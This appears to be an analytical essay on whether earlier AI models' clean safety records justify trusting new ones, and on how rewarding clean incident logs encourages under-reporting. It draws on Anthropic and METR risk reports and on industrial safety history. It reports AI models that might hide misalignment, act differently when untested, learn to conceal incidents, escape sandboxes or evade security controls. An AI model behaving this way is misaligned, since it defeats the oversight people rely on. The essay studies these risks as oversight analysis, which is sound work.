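Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues from past models to present ones. It covers the models in place on 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model, Model 2. One part assesses the risk that a misaligned model (one that pursues unintended or unacceptable aims) would use its access within an organisation to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic distinguishes *pervasive* misalignment, which occurs across a wide range of inputs, from *context-dependent* misalignment, which occurs only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss.

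The report's Claim 3 is that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. One of its four supporting claims is based on experience with earlier Anthropic models. The reasoning is that Anthropic trained those models in similar ways, would have detected severe pervasive misalignment in them, and found none. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already had a section on experience with prior models. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued in a still earlier report that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would also apply to future models within a specified scope.

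The premise about detection matters most. It depends on the report's Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. The evidence is that the models are bad at reasoning without writing out their steps and at disguising their actions. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but objects that this evidence comes from evaluations, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he also asks how Anthropic can be sure it would notice misalignment when it failed to notice three incidents among 141,006 test runs.

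That objection is strong, but it applies to only half of the premise. Anthropic can be confident of detecting misalignment only if its models can't hide it and people or monitors examine enough of what the models do. The incidents are evidence against the second condition but not the first, because Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to conceal evidence in them and that the company found them once it searched.

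An assessor might start with a 10% probability that Anthropic's way of training produces severe pervasive misalignment. If Anthropic had a 90% chance of detecting such misalignment when it was present, finding none lowers the probability to 1.1%. With a 50% chance of detection, the probability falls only to 5.3%, and with no chance of detection, it stays at 10%. Several generations of models with no detected misalignment add little evidence if the same kind of monitoring would have missed it in all of them.

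Anthropic can defend the premise that it found no severe pervasive misalignment, since it says the models in the incidents never stopped trying to solve the exercises they had been given. But Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" and cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz points out that the narrow condition for context-dependent misalignment could be that a model is confident nobody is testing it. A clean test record would be no evidence against that kind of misalignment, which the report covers in a separate claim stated with less confidence.

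The premise of similar training is the hardest for outsiders to check, and similar training can still differ. Mowshowitz lists several departures from normal practice that the report disclosed, including training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and exposing models' written reasoning to grading pressure. That pressure could teach a model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning, which would also weaken the premise about detection.

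The models have become more capable too. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. If weaker models couldn't hide misalignment, that is only limited evidence that a stronger one can't. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that capabilities or behaviour could change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

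### METR's review

In October, METR published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers leaned towards agreeing that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

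METR's agreement modestly supports Anthropic's conclusion. METR describes its review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, although it made no redactions and METR changed none of its own conclusions.

How long the agreed conclusion will last depends on the reason for the agreement. If a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do catastrophic harm, the next model may not be safe. Capabilities are also getting harder to measure with the available tests. In June 2026, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR judged the advance roughly in line with the existing trend and thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

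METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is a separate assessment from November, based on far more access to private data. It covers the danger that models speed up AI research itself. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for that danger.

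### The case for keeping the history

Anthropic's records of earlier models are still useful evidence about a new one, because successive models share training methods and safeguards. A strict reading of the IEC 61508 rule would discard that evidence and return the upper bound to 100% after every upgrade. Salako and colleagues find it most disturbing to neglect useful evidence where the required reliability is very high, because direct evidence is scarcest there. Evaluators can also use the records to choose tests, since a way around a sandbox that worked for one model is an obvious one to try on the next.

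The record remains most useful for the parts of the system that stay the same. If the operator changes the model but keeps the network filter, the filter's past successes are still good evidence as long as the new model makes similar attempts to get out. They are weaker evidence if the new model is better at hacking. The old model's habit of stopping itself is even more doubtful evidence, because the operator has replaced the model that had it. Giving the whole record a single weight hides these differences, so the operator should judge the agent's restraint and each barrier separately.

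Any claim based on earlier models should also have a date. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) limits its assessment to agents in use between 16 February and 16 March, and Anthropic's August report stops at 15 July. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident bound on the risk even a few months ahead. If an operator states the model, permissions and dates behind a clean record, readers can at least check what has changed since.

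## What happens when a good incident record is rewarded?

The calculations so far assume that the operator logs incidents the same way no matter what depends on the log. That assumption becomes doubtful once a bonus, a contract or permission to expand is at stake. The effect depends on whether the reward is for having no incidents or for containing the ones that occur.

### Two ways to get a clean quarter

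Suppose a team that runs an agent expects two incidents a quarter, and its employer pays a bonus of \$100,000 for a quarter with none in the log. If $\lambda$ is the expected number of incidents and $d$ the detection probability, the number in the log follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda d$, so

$$P(\text{clean record})=e^{-\lambda d}.$$

The team can raise this probability by preventing incidents, which lowers $\lambda$, or by recording fewer of them, which lowers $d$.

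| What the team does | Expected incidents | Expected entries in the log | Chance of a clean quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 14% |
| Prevents half of the incidents | 1 | 1 | 37% |
| Leaves half of the incidents out of the log | 2 | 1 | 37% |
| Redefines "incident" so that three in four no longer count | 2 | 0.5 | 61% |
| Stops looking | 2 | 0 | 100% |

Halving the incidents and halving the reporting are each worth about \$23,000 a quarter to the team in expected bonus. But prevention may take weeks of engineering or tighter permissions that slow the agent down, while recording less takes almost no effort. The team can record less without lying, by deciding that a blocked request wasn't really an incident or by putting off searching the logs until next quarter.

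The bonus also makes the record less informative. Suppose a careful team averages one incident a quarter and a careless team averages two. If both report honestly, the careful team is 2.7 times as likely to have a clean quarter and 55 times as likely to have four in a row. If the careless team reports only half of its incidents, the two teams are equally likely to have a clean record over any period, and a buyer can no longer tell them apart from their records.

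Training an agent to avoid recorded incidents can likewise teach it to conceal them, as research that Ezell and colleagues cite suggests.

### Paying for containment instead

An employer might try to avoid these problems by rewarding contained incidents, which are at least evidence about the barriers. Suppose the team gets \$1,000 for each one. With 20 contained incidents it earns \$20,000, and it would lose \$10,000 of that by repairing a misconfigured tool that causes half of them. Suppose also that containment fails once in 100 incidents. If the team neglected prevention until there were 200 incidents, it would earn nearly ten times as much, but the expected number of severe failures would rise from 0.2 to 2.

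The employer could pay for the *share* of incidents contained, so that the team doesn't earn more just by logging more incidents. The team could then count trivial events as incidents. If it adds 80 mistyped addresses that the network filter rejected to the 20 real incidents, the log shows 100 successes out of 100. The upper bound on $q$, the chance that containment fails, falls from 14% to 3%, although the barriers haven't changed. The team could get the same result by giving the agent easy opportunities to overstep and logging each block as a real incident. Deliberate barrier tests are useful, but the team has to log them separately from real incidents.

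Rewarding a high share of contained incidents can even penalise prevention. Suppose 18 of the 20 incidents are easy to contain, two are hard, and containment fails in one of the hard ones. The share contained is 95%. If the team then prevents all the easy incidents, the share falls to 50%, even though the agent oversteps less often and the number of severe failures has not risen.

### Do safety bonuses make people hide injuries?

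Employers have rewarded workers for good safety records for decades, so we have some evidence of how people respond. For *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012), the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reviewed the research and interviewed more than 50 experts and officials. Several of them said that paying workers for low injury rates may discourage reporting, especially when injuries are easy to hide or when one report costs a whole team its bonus.

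There was little research behind the suspicion that rewarding low injury rates discourages reporting. GAO found six studies of safety incentive programmes, and only one tested whether paying for low injury rates changes reporting. That study surveyed nurses in two states about reporting where they worked and found no effect, but the nurses' impressions may have been wrong. Another study found signs that a different policy, drug testing after accidents at a retail chain, deterred workers from reporting minor injuries that were easy to hide.

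Under-reporting is a plausible effect of safety bonuses, but GAO's review doesn't establish how large it is. The effect is hard to measure partly because an injury that a worker hides doesn't appear in the employer's data, and researchers seldom have access to medical records. An AI agent's sessions usually leave transcripts, so an outsider can count the incidents again if the operator keeps the transcripts and grants access.

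### Paying for luck

Even if everybody reports honestly, a bonus may mostly reward chance. In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) analysed 15 years of monthly data from ten construction companies. TRIR, the total recordable incident rate, is the number of work injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked, counting only those that need more than first aid or have worse consequences. The researchers concluded that changes in TRIR were 96 to 98% random, and that predicting a company's future rate reasonably well took at least 100 months of data.

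In one example, Hallowell and colleagues compare a company that had 7 injuries in 980,000 hours with one that had 24 in 6 million. The rates are 1.4 and 0.8, but the 95% intervals run from 0.69 to 2.95 and from 0.54 to 1.19, so the difference could easily be chance. They write that companies that use the rate to judge performance are therefore "likely rewarding nothing more than random variation". Prevention may still work, but a yearly rate is usually too noisy to show whether it did.

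Rewarding a record of no failures favours people who have had few chances to fail. In *The Zero Mortality Paradox in Surgery*, Dimick and Welch studied five risky operations using data from Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. For each operation, they compared the death rate in 2000 at hospitals that had recorded no deaths from 1997 to 1999 with the rate at all other hospitals. The rates didn't differ significantly for four of the operations. For pancreatic cancer surgery, 11.2% of patients died at the hospitals with perfect records, compared with 8.7% elsewhere.

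MDedge reported that the hospitals with perfect records had also treated fewer patients. If 8.7% of patients die on average, a hospital that performs ten of these operations in three years has a 40% chance of recording no deaths, while one that performs 100 has about a 1 in 9,000 chance. A prize for zero deaths would therefore go mainly to hospitals that rarely do the operation. Similarly, a customer who insists on an AI agent with no incidents may choose the one that has been used least.

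### Paying for the wrong thing

In March 2005, explosions at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. According to GAO, the refinery had paid bonuses for low rates of injury and illness. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which BP set up afterwards, found that the company had considerably improved *personal safety*, meaning protection from accidents such as slips and falls. BP had taken its falling injury rate as a sign that its *process safety*, the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions, was also acceptable. But the panel found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five of BP's US refineries, and thought incidents and near misses probably went unreported.

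The panel's report shows that a company can get better at what it measures and remain exposed to the failure it most needs to prevent. It doesn't show that the bonuses contributed to the explosion, because the panel had no mandate to find the cause. Like BP, other refining and chemical companies typically relied on personal injury figures at the time, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's review, *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025). Hallowell and colleagues later found no association between recordable injury rates and deaths in their construction data, although deaths are so rare that a weak association would be hard to detect.

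In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people, including nine employees of the rig's owner, the offshore drilling contractor Transocean. Even after the explosion, Transocean's formula would have paid executives an above-target safety bonus, and the company called 2010 its best year for safety by certain statistical measures. Barr (2011) wrote in *Bonuses come first at Transocean* that those statistics ignored the deaths.

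Transocean's *Form 10-K/A*, an amended annual report, explains that the company's injury rate included deaths but counted each one the same as any other recordable injury. The rate for 2010 was 0.74 over 40.4 million hours of work, or about 150 injuries. Without the nine deaths, it would have been about 0.70. From 2008 to 2010, the rate fell from 0.86 to 0.77 to 0.74, while employee deaths rose from two to four to nine. In its report on 2009, Transocean called the 0.77 its "best-ever" rate in the same sentence that mentioned the four deaths.

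The other half of the safety bonus depended on a score for how severe each incident could have been, much like a score for how close an agent's contained incidents came to disaster. An incident that could have killed someone got 30 points. Even if Transocean gave each of the nine deaths 30 points, the deaths would have added only 270 points to the year's total of 7,133, which was better than the target.

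The two measures together produced a payout of 115% of the target for safety. The chief executive recommended paying nothing for the injury rate, and the board's compensation committee agreed, which left executives with 67.4% of the target. The committee had also cut bonuses because of deaths in 2008 and 2009. It could partly correct the formula only because everyone knew about the deaths. A board would have no reason to override a bonus for an AI team whose severe failure nobody had noticed.

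Severity scores are also easy to influence. At Transocean, managers scored the incidents at their own rigs and facilities, though the company reviewed their decisions. In 2009, the company stopped giving credit for mitigating factors. Under the new rules, the 2008 score would have been 43.5 instead of 34.0. An AI operator could improve its figures just as much by starting to give such credit.

### Who would reward an agent's record?

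Insurers, customers and developers all have reasons to use incident records. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) lists estimating risks for insurance policies as one use of incident data. According to GAO, many insurers already consider injury rates when they set workers' compensation premiums. An insurer that priced AI cover by the number of known incidents would offer the best terms to operators who detected the fewest.

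Customers can create the same pressure without directly paying for a clean record. In a GAO survey of American manufacturers that did contract work, 38% of those whose customers had asked for injury rates paid workers for keeping the rates low, compared with 13% of those whose customers had not asked. The requests may not explain the whole difference, because large manufacturers were more likely to have such bonuses and customers may ask large suppliers more often. Still, a supplier that needs a low rate to win contracts could plausibly pass the pressure on to the people who report the injuries.

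A developer deciding whether to release a model faces this conflict itself, because it gains from the release and also decides how hard to look for incidents. Anthropic knew of its four test incidents only because it had searched for them. A competitor that had never searched could truthfully say it knew of none. Customers or regulators who compared only the two totals would penalise Anthropic for searching.

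Outside assessments can have a similar weakness if companies control whether they appear in them. In METR's pilot risk assessment of early 2026, any of the four participating companies could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its private information. There is no evidence that any company withdrew to avoid an embarrassing finding, but the published report would look much the same if one had.

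METR was open about this and about other compromises. It left some unflattering claims about the companies out of the report because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. In return, it saw internal models and their unedited reasoning, and the companies had no right to approve the final report. These compromises may be reasonable for a pilot. If insurers or customers start to treat participation as a sign of safety, the assessor should name the participants at the start and announce any withdrawal.

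### Duties that begin with knowledge

A legal duty to report takes some of these choices away from the company. According to Wei and Heim, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted such duties specifically for general-purpose AI by November 2025. The EU's AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to national regulators. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety incidents to the state, and it creates a channel for reports from the public.

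The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that reporting duties begin only when a company knows about an incident. The wording of SB 53 and the AI Act largely supports this. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, generally gives a provider 15 days after becoming aware of a serious incident, with shorter limits for the worst cases. Anthropic's earliest known break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. If it had met the legal definition of an incident with a 15-day deadline, the 15 days would have started only after those seven months, and would not have started at all if Anthropic had never searched.

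The AI Act partly closes this gap, because it also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their products perform in use. But many agents fall outside that category, and a duty to monitor doesn't set a standard for how thoroughly providers must search old transcripts.

The definition of a reportable incident matters just as much. Wei and Heim find the AI Act's definition somewhat ambiguous and describe how companies in other industries have used vague rules. When the US road safety regulator asked carmakers for documents about safety defects without saying clearly which ones, some denied that the problems concerned safety, and one of these later recalled its cars for the same problems.

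A precise definition can leave loopholes too. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, so companies didn't report thefts in which the intruder had also taken the key. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari that found complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole.

According to The Next Web, OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. Such a rule would cover many incidents that cause no serious harm and leave less room to argue about severity, but the company would still have to notice the incident. Researchers said soon afterwards that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites the company had not disclosed.

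### The case for rewarding safety anyway

If nobody rewards safety or penalises failure, an operator bears the full cost of prevention while other people may suffer most of the harm. Some evidence suggests that money changes this. Workers' compensation makes many employers' premiums depend partly on their past claims, and the economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi linked it to fewer deaths at work in the United States. Kesari found that complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report data breaches to the state attorney general. Wei and Heim suggest that the prospect of reporting may have deterred unsafe practices.

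In both cases the researchers measured something companies can't easily hide, either deaths at work or complaints made by consumers. GAO's review also includes three studies in which incentive programmes reduced injury rates, but those studies didn't measure how much of the fall was due to under-reporting. One of the three found that rewards for safe behaviour, such as pointing out hazards, were associated with fewer injuries, while rewards for low injury rates had no effect.

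Companies disagree about whether to link pay to safety. In CSRA's *Annual Safety in Practice Report* (2025), a survey by the construction research alliance that Hallowell directs, 63% of companies tied no pay to safety measures. All of these companies worried that leaders would overreact and that minor injuries would get too much attention. Another 33% tied executives' or managers' pay to safety measures, most often to build commitment to safety. The alliance has campaigned against the use of injury rates, so the companies it surveys may be more sceptical than most.

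The evidence therefore supports making operators pay for severe harm that outsiders can verify more than it supports paying them for logging few incidents. Liability has limits for AI agents too. Two of the organisations affected by Anthropic's tests hadn't detected the intrusions, and a victim who doesn't know about a break-in can't sue. A small operator may also risk causing far more damage than it could pay for, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it little more than the threat of bankruptcy. Compulsory insurance would help with this second problem, as long as the insurer doesn't simply count incidents.

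### Making disclosure cheaper than hiding

The team with the \$100,000 bonus gains about \$23,000 by leaving an average of one incident a quarter out of the log. Let $G$ be this gain, $a$ the chance that an audit finds the hidden incident, and $F$ the fine for hiding it. For a team that cares only about money, hiding stops paying when

$$aF>G.$$

If audits find one hidden incident in ten, the fine has to be more than about \$233,000. If they find half, about \$47,000 is enough. Protected reporting lowers $G$, better audits raise $a$, and heavier penalties raise $F$.

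The best-known protected reporting system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States. Aviation staff report safety problems to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received over two million reports since 1975, and Wei and Heim credit it with uncovering hazards that other sources had missed. Fear of legal consequences commonly discourages reporting in other fields too. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't demand the reports.

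The aviation model doesn't always work in other industries. When US rail regulators set up a similar system, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim see obstacles in AI as well. Developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details, and the labour unions that help run another of aviation's voluntary programmes hardly exist in the AI industry. There are also so few leading developers that removing a company's name from a report may not hide its identity.

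Protected reports can help engineers find hazards, but they can't establish an incident rate, because nobody knows what share of incidents people report. A regulator that wants both lessons and accountability may need two systems. Wei and Heim note that a single system rarely serves both purposes, since people won't volunteer information to an agency that might fine them for it.

Audits are a better way to check the count. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and operators keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. An auditor could check a random sample of sessions for incidents missing from the operator's log. The auditor should be independent, because the BP panel criticised reliance on internal auditors. Keeping these records should also be compulsory, because companies that fear lawsuits may keep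 fewer on purpose, as Wei and Heim point out.

Operators should also be rewarded for searching. Paying for each incident found would again encourage them to relabel trivial events as incidents, so it is better to pay for how much of the work a search covers and how many planted failures it catches. An honest team earns about \$13,500 a quarter on average from the original bonus. The employer could instead pay that amount whenever the log passes a test with planted failures, whatever real incidents it contains, so that the team would gain nothing by leaving one out.

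After Texas City, the refining industry adopted a standard that divides process safety indicators into four tiers, the first two suitable for public reporting and the other two for internal use. An AI operator could similarly publish severe failures and use minor incidents internally to find weak barriers. Staff have less reason to hide minor incidents if no premium or contract depends on them.

Penalties are still necessary for deliberate concealment, and they have to be much heavier than whatever a company loses by reporting. But even a very large fine for concealment can't make a team look for incidents, because a team that doesn't look has nothing to conceal. An insurer could deal with this by giving a discount for a clean record only if the operator's log has recorded, say, 20 out of 20 planted failures, so that a team that stopped looking would lose its discount.
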